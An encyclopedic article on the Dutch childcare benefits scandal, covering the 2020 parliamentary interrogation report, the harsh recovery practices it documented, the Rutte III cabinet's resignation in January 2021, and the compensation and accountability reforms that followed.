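# The "Ongekend onrecht" parliamentary inquiry and the fall of the Rutte III cabinet

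## How a small error became a demand for a whole year's benefit

The Dutch childcare benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*) concerns tens of thousands of parents whom the Dutch tax authority pursued, mostly between 2005 and 2019, for money it had paid them towards childcare. Many had only lost a receipt or left a form unsigned, but officials often treated them as fraudsters. In 2020 the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, examined the affair in a parliamentary interrogation, a short form of inquiry with hearings under oath. The committee published its report, officially titled *Unprecedented injustice* in English, on 17 December 2020, and the third cabinet of prime minister Mark Rutte resigned over its findings on 15 January 2021. The report reconstructs at length how the recoveries worked.

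Childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) has existed since 2005. Parents estimate their income and childcare hours, receive the money in advance, and settle with the state after the year ends. They pay the part of the childcare bill that the benefit does not cover, called the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions, the method of calculation and the budget. The Benefits office, a department of the Tax and Customs Administration under the Ministry of Finance, awards, checks and recovers the benefit.

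The office ran three other benefits, but the childcare benefit left more room for error. A parent had to prove how many hours of care the child had received, what the provider had charged, and that she had paid every invoice in full. Even a parent who met all the conditions could end up in debt. Maaike van Tuyll, the childcare director at Social Affairs, testified that misjudging the hours by thirty minutes a day could add up to €1,200 over a year. Because the benefit rises as income falls, the parents least able to repay received the largest advances and could therefore owe the most. Until 2011 the office's computer systems were so poor that it could check claims only after awarding the benefit, sometimes five years later.

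A hardship clause, which lets an authority depart from a rule when its effect would be unreasonably harsh, might have helped in the worst cases. The Council of State advises on bills, and its separate judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes. In 2004 the Council recommended a hardship clause for the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, the law that governs all four benefits. The cabinet refused. According to the interrogation committee's summary, it argued that an office handling so many payments had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would jam it. Members of the House drafted an amendment with a general hardship clause but never put it to a vote. Politicians were in a hurry, mainly because a new healthcare system depended on one of the other benefits, and the act took effect in 2005 without the clause.

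### All or nothing

The law did not require the office to set parents' benefit at zero, the practice that did the most damage. In 2009 the office was investigating childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, that advertised "free" childcare and let parents skip the personal contribution. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit of these parents at zero. He advised assessing each case individually and reducing the benefit instead, but he called the strict reading "arguable", provided that parents got the chance to show what costs they did have. The office adopted the strict reading without putting the choice to any politician, and went to court to have it confirmed.

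The judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach, and the office extended it from unpaid contributions to administrative mistakes. An error on one week's timesheet or a missing signature could cost a parent the entire year's benefit, although the text of the law did not require the signature.

The Childcare Act ties the benefit to the costs of childcare, and the judges took this to mean that a parent who could not prove full payment was entitled to nothing. Section 26 of the General Act makes a parent liable for the whole of any overpayment, so a parent with no entitlement had to repay everything she had received that year. Sjoerd Zijlstra, a law professor who surveyed the case law for the interrogation committee, traced this reasoning from 2011 onwards. In 2013 the judges ruled against a woman who argued that the recovery had caused her serious financial hardship. In June 2016 they ruled explicitly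 that the office could not take into account the costs a parent had proved she paid. The office had told them that any threshold, such as 95% of costs paid, would be arbitrary and that parents would adjust their behaviour to it. As late as 2018 a parent lost a year's benefit because €190 of a €17,062 bill remained unpaid.

The judges first departed from this approach on 24 April 2019, when they decided that a gap of €115.44 on costs of €11,891 was too small to justify reducing the benefit to zero. On 23 October 2019 they abandoned the approach altogether. In one of that day's two rulings, annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), they explained that the many recovery cases before them had gradually shown them how serious the financial consequences were. From then on, the office had to weigh those consequences against the purpose of the recovery.

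A.T. Marseille, a professor of administrative law, told the interrogation committee he was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate rule if the office had adopted one. Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely, because the judges had called the strict reading binding. Marseille accepted that section 26 is strict, but thought the judges had misread the Childcare Act and should have admitted it. The reversal supports him on that point, because parliament had not softened the legislation in the meantime. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the judicial division, attributed the original choice to the text of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time, and conceded that the judges had stayed too long in a "strict groove". The Council of State (Raad van State) similarly concluded in a later review of its own case law that its judges could and should have changed course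 earlier, and it apologised to the parents.

The Minister van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), a decree of 20 December, put a proportionate rule in place and backdated it to the day of the October rulings. The finance minister illustrated the rule with a parent who receives €9,000 towards a €10,000 bill but pays the provider only €9,500. Her benefit becomes 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, and the office reclaims €450.

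### Whole groups of parents at once

The group-based approach determined whose papers the office searched for faults, and how thoroughly. If the office found a fault, the all-or-nothing approach determined how much the parent owed. The office was already stopping and checking the benefits of all parents at suspect childcare providers before 2013, but in that year the practice gained an organisation and a budget.

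In the spring of 2013 Dutch media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Childcare benefit had no part in it. All the same, the Tax and Customs Administration set up an anti-fraud management team in May, and in August that team created the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a "combined team for tackling facilitators", meaning people who organise fraud by others. (A self-learning risk-classification model selected individual applications for manual checks; that was a separate instrument.)

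Under a business case drawn up in 2013, the office received €25 million a year for extra checks, €16.5 million of it from the childcare budget at Social Affairs, and had to earn the sum back each year by reducing incorrect awards. Gerard Blankestijn, then director of the office, testified that the name "fraud business case" had been a poor choice, because the proceeds came from regular work such as correcting faulty applications. The arrangement therefore gave the office a financial interest in errors of every kind. Agaath Cleyndert succeeded him in December 2018. On her second day, she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the preceding months on checks to meet the business case.

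The CAF investigated providers and sent its conclusions to the office, but could not stop benefits itself. Until mid-2016 the office commonly responded with a "soft stop", ending the benefit of every client from a future date and telling the parents to prove their entitlement before then. In February 2014 the management team lowered the standard for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. That same month Hans Blokpoel, who led the CAF, described its client groups as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". No figures supported this "80/20" ratio. Blokpoel testified that he had meant it as a warning that innocent people would suffer with the guilty, but his superior accepted the approach anyway. CAF investigations of childcare providers hardly ever led to a prosecution, but parents often lost their benefit as a result of them.

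CAF 11, the case that exposed these methods, began with two reports from a municipal health service about the childminding agency Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the office decided to stop the benefits of around 302 parents who used the agency. Inspectors first visited Dadim only in late May. After that visit the tax authority, its investigation service and the prosecutors concluded that they had no evidence of fraud there, but the office still went ahead with stopping the benefits.

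The Nationale ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) ("no power play but fair play") describes what happened next to the parents. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, put their number at 232, the agency's own count, which the office could neither confirm nor deny. The parents learned in July 2014 that their benefit would end on 1 September, and the office asked for their evidence only afterwards. If it judged the evidence insufficient, it did not say what was missing or give any parent a second chance to supply it. Many could not pay for childcare from September without the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had then failed to pay the full year's costs, so the office also reclaimed the benefit for January to August, and in many cases for 2012 or 2013 as well. The parents lodged 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline for 41%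 of them, by an average of eighteen months.

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled against the office in a CAF 11 case. The judges held that the office had broken the rules on suspending benefits and that it had to assess the months before the stop separately.

### The malice or gross negligence label

A parent with a benefit debt could ask for a repayment plan with monthly payments set according to her means. She made these payments for two years, and for another three the office could deduct the remaining debt from her benefits and tax refunds. If the office considered the debt a result of malice or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*), it refused the plan, and she had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, whatever her income. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and collection generally had no end date. Debt counsellors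 could also refuse to help her.

An example that Marseille gave the interrogation committee shows how the practices compounded. A parent receives €10,000 in benefit and cannot prove €100 of her €1,000 personal contribution, or 10%. If the office had cut her benefit by the same percentage, it would have reclaimed €1,000, and Marseille believed the courts would have allowed that. Under the even milder formula in the 2019 decree, €100 missing from a total bill of €11,000 would cost her about €91. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owes the full €10,000. If she gets an income-based payment plan and can spare €50 a month, she pays €1,200 over two years and the office stops asking for the other €8,800, apart from the possible deductions. If she has been given the label, she owes about €417 a month for 24 months.

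Officials applied the label freely. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen, a junior minister, reported in March 2020 that the tax authority had labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. According to internal memoranda of late 2019, it had rejected around two-thirds of requests for income-based plans on this ground, often without a second official checking the decision. A common reason was that a parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped. The office looked for malice or gross negligence only in debts above a threshold, €1,500 at first and €10,000 a year from mid-2016. This made the label more likely for people who owed childcare benefit, where the all-or-nothing approach had made debts large, and for the parents with the lowest incomes. An official memorandum of February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit,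 without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. When the committee reported, it was still unclear whether the office had done this.

In December 2020 Van Huffelen added that 94% of the labels in a random sample were unjustified by present-day criteria. This included labels for which officials had recorded no proper reason or had not told the parent the grounds, as well as those with no clear evidence of malice or gross negligence. Some of these parents may therefore have been to blame, but the office had almost never established that the parents it labelled were, and it had still denied them affordable repayment.

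### How the affair came out

Ms González Pérez, the lawyer of several CAF 11 parents, had complained to the Nationale ombudsman in February 2016. In his report of 9 August 2017, the ombudsman called the office's action disproportionately harsh and recommended apologies and compensation. The Ministry of Finance treated CAF 11 as an isolated case that it had already dealt with. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair widely known in September 2018. Their continued questions led officials to concede in June 2019 that the grounds for the CAF 11 investigation had been too weak.

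Menno Snel, then state secretary for finance, had meanwhile asked an outside committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, for advice. Its interim report of 14 November 2019 found "institutional bias" in CAF 11, meaning that the office had assumed fraud from the outset solely because the parents belonged to the group under investigation. That assumption had then carried over into work instructions, the handling of objections, debt collection and even new applications. Critics thought Donner, who had been vice-president of the Council of State while its judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach, was too gentle on them. Snel accepted the findings the next day. He resigned on 18 December 2019, two days before the decree that ended the all-or-nothing approach.

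## What the interrogation committee did and what it found

When State Secretary Menno Snel resigned in December 2019, it was still unclear who in government had known what about the recoveries. On 27 May 2020 Bart Snels (not to be confused with Snel), a House member for the green party GroenLinks, tabled a motion for an inquiry into the political decisions behind the recoveries. The House adopted the motion on 2 June and installed the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee on 2 July, with orders to report before Christmas.

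The parliamentary interrogation was then four years old. Witnesses testify under oath in a full parliamentary inquiry (*parlementaire enquête*), the heaviest instrument of the House (Tweede Kamer), but not at an ordinary hearing. A full inquiry takes long preparation, and the members who designed the interrogation wanted sworn testimony without it. Their protocol took effect on 7 July 2016 for a five-year trial, according to the House's *Evaluatie Tijdelijk protocol parlementaire ondervraging*. The members explained in a House debate that they needed no new law because the existing inquiry act already allowed a short inquiry built around hearings. The plan did not include extensive research in files, but a House working group later found that the committees had done it anyway and that the experience had been good.

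Van Dam's committee was the third to use the instrument. It demanded documents on two subjects, a ministerial anti-fraud committee and the government's response to the ombudsman's 2017 report on CAF 11. Its terms of reference limited it to papers that had reached a deputy director-general or someone more senior. (The House did later hold a full inquiry into fraud policy, which reported in 2024.)

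The committee's eight members each came from a different party or group: Chris van Dam (CDA, chair), Kuiken (PvdA, vice-chair), Van Wijngaarden (VVD), Van Aalst (PVV), Belhaj (D66), Van der Lee (GroenLinks), Renske Leijten (SP) and Van Kooten-Arissen, who sat for her own list. The ministers and state secretaries whose conduct the committee examined came from four of those parties, the CDA, PvdA, VVD and D66. The committee questioned politicians, senior officials and other insiders in public from 16 to 26 November 2020 and presented its report on 17 December.

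The House asked the interrogation committee to investigate what ministers and the most senior officials had known and done between 2013 and November 2019, when Donner's committee gave its interim advice. The interrogation committee could go back to 2005 when examining the all-or-nothing approach. Its remit excluded lower-ranking officials and the compensation of parents after November 2019. It also excluded the House itself, which the committee was to mention only where the House had played a prominent part. Because the House also left out blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, the report has only a short passage on the risk-classification model. For that passage, the committee relied on the findings of the Dutch data protection authority.

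### Papers that came late or not at all

The committee sent its demands for documents to eight ministries in July and set 1 September as the deadline. The Ministry of Finance delivered six folders that day, fourteen on 15 September, ten on 1 October and a last small batch on 10 November, six days before the hearings began. It blamed the delay on the size and timing of the demand. The committee did not believe this, since several earlier investigations had already covered the same ground. The ministry had also blacked out as irrelevant some passages that the committee thought relevant.

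The missing notes were a more serious problem. The committee had explicitly asked for the comments that ministers wrote on officials' memoranda, which are needed to establish what a minister knew. Social Affairs at first sent hardly any, and supplied enough only after a second request. The Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's own ministry, sent papers with some underlining but no comments. Rutte testified that his ministry was very small and did almost everything orally. A week before the report appeared, officials informally gave the committee documents bearing the finance state secretary's handwriting. The committee had earlier received the same documents without the handwriting, and the versions with it surfaced only because of a freedom of information request.

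The committee concluded that it could not rule out gaps in its reconstruction. Such gaps could affect its findings about individual ministers, because when it accepted that a minister did not know something, it often had little evidence beyond the minister's own testimony and the absence of a document contradicting it.

In his speech to the House on 17 December, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) described problems beyond bad archives. He accused the government of choosing, several times, what to disclose with a legal or political outcome in mind. It had done this when informing the House, when answering freedom of information requests, and even when compiling files for the courts. The committee added that ministries regularly stretched the protection of officials' "personal policy views", the ground for withholding documents that was nicknamed the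 "Rutte doctrine".

### The Palmen memorandum

The committee came back several times to the example of Sandra Palmen, the technical coordinator of the Benefits office, whose task was to see that it applied the law correctly. In November 2016, shortly after the ombudsman announced his investigation of CAF 11, the office's management team asked her to examine the case. She delivered her memorandum on 13 March 2017, five days after the Council of State ruled against the office. Palmen wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to uphold the complaint of the parents' lawyer, González Pérez, and to offer compensation, possibly through settlements. She also asked how the management team could have let officials stop the benefits of 300 people without work instructions, and then ignore objections for two years.

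The management team met the next day, but Blankestijn, the director, testified that it did not discuss the content of the memorandum. The office went on reviewing parents one by one. In the talks that followed, it kept asking González Pérez for more documents until she broke off the talks. When officials briefed Snel and his predecessor, Eric Wiebes, on the ombudsman's report later that year, they did not mention Palmen's advice. Blankestijn saw nothing strange in that because, he said, the office was doing exactly what the ombudsman wanted, which covered all of Palmen's points. But her main point was that parents should be compensated, which the ombudsman had also recommended, and the office left parents to file their own claims for damages.

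The memorandum resurfaced on 4 June 2019, as ministry officials were discovering how weak the case against the CAF 11 parents had been. They referred to it in a factsheet that Snel received the following morning. Two days later he received a new set of factsheets that omitted both the reference and a statement that staff checking the parents' papers had been ordered to find something. The committee could not establish who was responsible for leaving the memorandum out. Donner's committee never received it. In October 2020 Pieter Omtzigt, a CDA member who had pursued the affair for years, asked for the memorandum, and the ministry sent the House a version without its most important passages. The House got the full text on 4 December, only after the interrogation committee had read those passages aloud at a hearing.

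Accounts differ on whether the most senior officials knew of the memorandum. Jaap Uijlenbroek, who had led the Tax and Customs Administration, and Manon Leijten, the top official at Finance, said under oath that they had been unaware of it, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation*. The article cites reporting by RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* that about twenty officials discussed the memorandum at crisis talks on 4 June 2019, with Uijlenbroek and Leijten present. Uijlenbroek also testified that he had been at a discussion with Snel about the first factsheets, though he could not recall it in any detail. Attending the crisis talks would have given both officials a chance to learn of the memorandum, but it would not show that they remembered it seventeen months later, so the word "lied" in the headline goes further than the article's evidence. *Stand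 van zaken moties en toezeggingen debat POK* (van Huffelen, 2021) reports that Rutte promised the House in January 2021 that an outside party would interview those involved.

### What the ministers knew

Frans Weekers was state secretary for finance from 2010 until early 2014. After the Bulgarian fraud he told the office's staff in person that enough was enough, and he approved the creation of the CAF. Yet earlier, in October 2012, when officials warned him that clients of De Appelbloesem faced repayments close to a normal annual salary, he had chosen a milder course than they advised, which was to reclaim only the unpaid personal contributions. He agreed to a detailed plan on 17 December, but two days later the Council of State upheld a full recovery in a similar case, and in February 2013 he let his officials demand the full amount. He testified that he had not felt free to depart from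 the law as the highest court read it. He also said he had not known that the office stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, that the slightest error could cost parents a year's benefits, or how readily officials applied the malice or gross negligence label.

Lodewijk Asscher, minister of social affairs from late 2012 to 2017, was responsible for the rules. In late 2013 he approved a project to force bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents whose records contained errors. The officials who proposed it called these parents "parents committing fraud", although they also noted that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. Asscher said he had not realised that the action against agencies would hit parents financially. He had received several warnings about the repayments. Parents wrote to him, and in August 2013 his officials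 described full recovery as a very severe penalty for people who did not know that "free" childcare was forbidden. A memorandum of February 2013 had already mentioned the large sums. Asscher testified that he had read it as a question about tightening the rules on gifts between parents and childminders, and that he regretted not asking more questions.

In late 2014 tax officials told Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, that the all-or-nothing approach could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed reclaiming only the contribution a parent had failed to pay. He supported this and was ready to raise it with Asscher if their officials could not agree. Social Affairs did not want to change the law, nobody came back to Wiebes about it, and he gave it no further thought. He said he learned of the group-based approach only from the ombudsman's report in August 2017. Five weeks after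 that report he told the House that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he described under oath as "idiotic".

Snel took office that October and regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case that his officials had solved. In February 2018 they told him that the label could keep people on a minimum income for years. He said he learned of the all-or-nothing approach only in May 2019, after the judges had first departed from it. By June he accepted that the CAF 11 parents had been right, but he waited for Donner before compensating them because the government's lawyers feared a precedent. He also let forced collection continue in other CAF cases until the House made him stop it in November.

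Tamara van Ark became state secretary at Social Affairs in the same month as Snel. She had to decide whether the state should pay childcare providers directly, which would have ended the large advances to parents. Her officials advised her to go ahead. Snel assured her that the tax authority could improve the existing system with less risk, and in April 2018 she dropped the plan. She testified that nobody had presented the all-or-nothing approach to her as part of the problem. Tax officials had included proportionate recovery in a presentation to her that March, but the committee found that she had not looked into the reason for it. In July she promised the House that she would explore proportionate recovery, but by December the work had not begun. She and Snel chose a proportionate rule on 9 October 2019, two weeks before the judges abandoned the old one.

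Finance minister Wopke Hoekstra preferred direct payment but accepted Van Ark's decision. He and Rutte knew about the affair by May 2019 at the latest, when the cabinet began to discuss it regularly.

Rutte had earlier chaired the ministerial anti-fraud committee, set up in June 2013. Its members, including Asscher, Weekers and later Wiebes, wanted to take a hard line on fraud by every possible means. But in a letter to parliament at the end of 2013, they distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action. The interrogation committee found that these ministers had helped to start the hard line, but that their meetings had virtually no influence on the Benefits office, whose campaign was already at full strength. Rutte conceded that the emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

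### Why nobody stopped it

The committee put much of the blame on the split between the ministry that made the rules and the ministry that applied them. Weekers could not change the Childcare Act, which was Asscher's responsibility, and when the House asked Asscher in 2014 about parents with high repayments, he referred the question to the state secretary for finance. Officials at the two ministries also had little contact. Van Tuyll became childcare director at Social Affairs in March 2016 but did not speak to the director of the Benefits office until two years later, which she called "stupid" in her testimony.

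Warnings also reached ministers one case at a time, first about De Appelbloesem, then about a childcare organisation called De Parel, and then about CAF 11. Ministers did not ask how many other parents were in the same position, and they barely mentioned the subject when they handed over to their successors. Because officials presented most of these cases as fraud, parents who complained looked like suspects. The committee called this tunnel vision. The regular progress reports did not correct it, because they focused on large numbers and performance targets and contained little about how recoveries affected families.

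Weekers and Wiebes blamed a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that kept information from reaching them. Some evidence supports this. In 2015 the authority's leading officials put on their action list that they should involve politicians in the "dilemma" of innocent parents caught up in group checks. The item stayed there for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of what had become of it. But blocked information explains the ministers' ignorance of the group-based approach and the label much better than it explains the survival of the all-or-nothing approach, because Weekers, Asscher and Wiebes had all heard about the repayments it led to by the end of 2014. The committee refused to accept any of these explanations as an excuse. It listed ten points at which ministers or senior officials could have chosen differently, from the missing hardship clause to Snel's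 decision to wait for Donner.

### The charge against all three branches of the state

The committee opened its report with an accusation that went beyond its four questions. It wrote that the administration, lawmakers and judges had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, above all the principle that the state should take people's individual circumstances into account as far as it can. The administration had run childcare benefit as a mass process. Cabinet and parliament had passed inflexible legislation under pressure from an overheated debate about fraud. The administrative judges had for years helped to sustain harsh enforcement that the law did not require. The committee was particularly struck by how they had argued away the general principles of good governance, which exist to protect citizens in need.

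The evidence for the three parts is uneven, because nearly all the hearings dealt with the administration. The committee had no mandate to investigate the House, so its case against the lawmakers depends mostly on the history of the legislation. A few episodes support that case. In November 2010 the House adopted a motion asking the cabinet to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, then minister of social affairs, replied that applicants were responsible for their own applications and could hold the agency liable, but De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months before. Some years later, in the case of De Parel, the House itself voted down a motion to reclaim only the personal contributions.

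The committee had Zijlstra's paper on the judges, which partly supports the charge against them. Zijlstra divided the all-or-nothing approach into seven elements and found three of them in the text of the law, including the parent's liability for the full overpayment. He traced the other four to the judges, who had held, for instance, that the office had no power to reduce the sum it reclaimed.

The judges' handling of proportionality is the central issue. Section 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act forbids decisions that do disproportionate harm, but another statute can limit the weighing of interests it requires. The judges read the benefit laws as such a limit, so they never considered whether a recovery was disproportionate. Zijlstra concluded that their test amounted to no test at all. Parents who invoked the European right to property also failed, because the judges held that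 an advance is not a possession. This is close to what the committee meant by arguing principles away. On the judges' reading of the statutes, however, leniency would have meant ruling against the law. The committee's charge therefore depends on whether that reading was necessary, and the judges' reversal in October 2019 suggests that it was not, at least for the Childcare Act.

The judges could say in their defence that few people had criticised their case law. Zijlstra found only two authors who had done so before October 2019. H.A. Elbert, a tax adviser, wrote about it in 2018, and Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, attacked it in a lecture on 5 April 2019 with several of the judges in the audience. The judges first departed from the strict line nineteen days later, but Zijlstra would not say how much weight the criticism had carried. Scheltema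 also argued that the office should have reinterpreted the law before the courts did, since it was better placed to act on the ombudsman's warnings. González Pérez, who had fought the office in court, defended the judges more strongly. She saw a more humane line in their rulings from 2013 onwards and blamed the office for ignoring it. Zijlstra acknowledged the rulings she cited but did not think they altered the hard line.

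The judges themselves came to agree with the committee on its main point. Van Ettekoven admitted that they had kept to the strict line too long, and the Council of State's later review included an apology. The judiciary also called for talks between the three branches. According to van Huffelen, the cabinet was preparing these in April 2021, together with a state commission on the rule of law.

Nobody knows how often the judges had incomplete files. Members of the House asked for the number of such cases up to 2018. Van Huffelen replied that there were about 16,000 appeals linked to childcare benefit from the benefit year 2006 to March 2021, but that the available data did not show on what grounds parents had lost. The cabinet decided against checking every file by hand because this would take staff away from compensating parents.

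## The cabinet's resignation and what changed in accountability

The first politician to step down over the committee's report was Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs who was no longer in the cabinet. On 14 January 2021 he resigned as leader of the Labour Party (PvdA) and as its lead candidate for the general election of 17 March. His departure made it harder for several ministers who had dealt with the recoveries to stay in office. On 15 January Rutte offered the King the resignation of his entire cabinet. Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left the government instead of staying on as a caretaker.

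### Why the whole cabinet resigned

Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do, even if they did not know about it. A minister who loses the confidence of the House has to resign, but the cabinet resigned in mid-January, before the House had debated the report. Responsibility was also hard to assign to individual ministers, because the interrogation committee had divided the blame between two ministries and a series of ministers, some of whom had left office years before. By resigning together, the ministers accepted responsibility for the government's conduct without settling each minister's share.

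In the *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, 2021), the cabinet's written response to the report, Rutte wrote that harsh rules, biased conduct and a failure to heed distress signals had violated the founding principles of the rule of law. He gave these failures as the reason for resigning and apologised to the parents and their children. He still asked the House to let the cabinet carry out a long list of reforms.

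A caretaker cabinet runs the country until a new one takes office, but the House can tell it to leave controversial subjects alone. That restriction had little effect here. The House wanted the cabinet to keep fighting the coronavirus pandemic, and on 23 January the cabinet imposed a night-time curfew. The election date did not change. Dutch cabinets customarily resign on the eve of a general election, so this one became a caretaker only two months earlier than it otherwise would have.

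The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* records that members disagreed about the value of the resignation when they debated it on 19 January. Klaas Dijkhoff, who led Rutte's party, the VVD, in the House, called it the right decision on the substance of the report. He argued that every institution parents should have been able to rely on had failed them. There had been no evil plan by a handful of villains, he said, and replacing one or two people would not solve the problem. He included the House among those institutions and apologised to the parents on behalf of his group.

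Geert Wilders, the leader of the PVV, replied that Rutte had been there throughout. Rutte had been prime minister since 2010, had chaired the ministerial anti-fraud committee, and would head the VVD's list again in two months. Lilian Marijnissen, the leader of the SP, reminded Dijkhoff that he had recently gone on the radio and dismissed a resignation as symbolic. The report was already out by then, so it could not have changed his mind. She concluded that the cabinet had left because staying had begun to look worse. Dijkhoff answered that he had feared for the pandemic response until opposition parties made clear that it could continue. He conceded that he had wondered whether people would understand a resignation after which the cabinet carried on and the election date stayed the same.

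Farid Azarkan of DENK objected to the talk of a failing system. In his view, the parents were victims of officials who had broken the law on ministers' orders. The law-breaking is well documented, for instance in the late decisions on objections, but the interrogation committee had found little sign of such orders and mostly found ministers who had not asked questions.

The VVD came first in the election of 17 March 2021 with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The SP lost five of its fourteen seats, although its member Renske Leijten had done much to expose the affair, while Pieter Omtzigt, the CDA's second candidate, drew more than 340,000 personal votes. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result is weak evidence that voters had forgiven the government. Rutte's fourth cabinet, made up of the same four parties, took office on 10 January 2022, with Hoekstra as foreign minister.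 The resignation therefore did little to punish Rutte, and its value depended on whether the government kept the promises that came with it.

### Money for the parents

The cabinet put compensation first. It promised €30,000, before any full assessment, to every parent harmed by the all-or-nothing approach or by the excessive pursuit of fraud, and wanted to start paying that month. It also opened talks with creditors, because many parents owed so much that the money would otherwise have gone straight to paying their debts.

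By late June 2021 about 18,000 parents had received the €30,000 payment, according to a progress letter from State Secretary Van Huffelen (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Parents recognised as victims also got a pause on debts, a right to have debts cancelled, and help from the municipality with housing, work or care. A parent could have a personal case handler review her whole file, and the office topped up the €30,000 if she was entitled to more. If that still did not cover her losses, she could take her claim to a separate committee on actual damage. The government had not yet decided what to do for the children and former partners of these parents, or for victims of errors in the other benefits.

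This design let the state pay quickly at the start but slowed the later stages, because each one required reconstructing again what had happened to a family years earlier. By October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward and the state had recognised 44,000 as victims. Paying 44,000 parents a flat €30,000 each would take only about €1.3 billion of a budget that was approaching €12 billion. The rest has to cover further damages, debts, the schemes for children and former partners, and the organisation that runs the programme. The government aimed to finish by the end of 2027, almost seven years after the cabinet resigned.

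### Laws, benefits and almost ninety actions

The cabinet had made the most effective legal changes before it resigned. A 2020 act put the proportionate rule from the 2019 decree into law and allowed the Benefits office to reclaim less in special circumstances. The office had also abolished the "malice or gross negligence" label, so in principle anyone with a benefit debt could now get a repayment plan based on their means.

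The system of advances remained, and in January 2021 the cabinet wrote that it could not prevent large repayment demands under that system. For childcare, it wanted to take the financing partly or wholly out of parents' hands and to drop conditions such as income and hours of care. This was close to the direct payment of providers that Van Ark had abandoned in 2018. The cabinet warned that replacing all the benefits would probably take years.

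Rutte's fourth cabinet planned to pay nearly all of working parents' childcare costs directly to providers from 2025. It postponed the start to 2027, and the next cabinet moved it to 2029. The old system was still in place in 2026.

The cabinet announced that each new law would be reviewed one year after taking effect (*invoeringstoets*). Officials would check whether the law worked as intended, whether the assumptions behind it still held, and how it affected the people it was meant for. This addressed the committee's complaint that ministers never looked at the effect of the rules on families. It would probably not have caught this affair, though, because the Benefits office checked early claims so late that a review in 2006 would have found few of the recoveries that later ruined people. Two other promises fit the problem better. The Benefits office would publish a yearly report on what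 was going wrong in practice, which the cabinet would pass on to parliament unfiltered, and ministries would look for laws that lacked a hardship clause.

The cabinet reserved €0.8 billion a year for the whole programme. In a progress letter of June 2021, Van Huffelen counted almost 90 actions under six themes, from the benefits themselves to the professional skills of civil servants. Some were concrete. The office had trained forty extra staff and, in a trial, helped 800 parents with their paperwork, which reduced recoveries. Many others were studies, training sessions or bills still to be drafted, including changes to the General Administrative Law Act to give proportionality more force.

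Van Huffelen intended each ministry to report on its own actions in its own letters, which made overall progress hard to follow. In May 2023 Inge van Dijk, a CDA member, asked for the reporting to take place at a fixed time each year. Rutte (2023) replied that he had asked the ministers concerned to report on the actions in their annual reports every May, preferably in a table. The House thus got a regular list two and a half years after the resignation. The list can show which actions a ministry has completed, but not whether parents in trouble now get a different answer.

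### What parliament gets to see

The Constitution obliges ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless disclosure would harm the interest of the state. Under the Rutte doctrine, ministries counted keeping officials' personal policy views confidential as part of that interest. In its January 2021 response, the cabinet defended this as an accepted practice because only ministers account for decisions in public, but it stopped using this as a reason to withhold information. It kept the other reasons, such as national security and privacy. A minister who wants to withhold a document must now first get an independent opinion from the ministry's own lawyers.

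The cabinet also promised to publish decision notes, the internal memoranda on which ministers base their decisions, with every bill, letter or policy paper it sends to parliament. It began on 1 July 2021 with notes on legislation and policy-making. Members can now see some of the warnings and alternatives that officials put to a minister without first knowing what to ask for. Had this been the practice in 2018, the House would have learned that Van Ark's officials had advised her to go ahead with direct payment. The practice would not have covered the Palmen memorandum, which never reached a minister as advice.

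The Open Government Act (*Wet open overheid*), which replaced the old freedom of information law on 1 May 2022, gives citizens less access than the new policy gives parliament. Ministries may still withhold officials' personal policy views from the public, although they must in principle release those used in formal decision-making, with the officials' names removed.

A ministry can follow these rules only if it can find its own documents. The cabinet admitted in January 2021 that its records were in poor order and planned to have a government commissioner working on them by 1 July. In June Van Huffelen called that date too optimistic.

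### The 2024 inquiry and the criminal complaints

The House followed the short interrogation with a full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services. Its committee, chaired by Michiel van Nispen of the SP, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law") in February 2024. Unlike the interrogation committee, it could examine the House's own conduct, as well as fraud policy outside childcare benefit.

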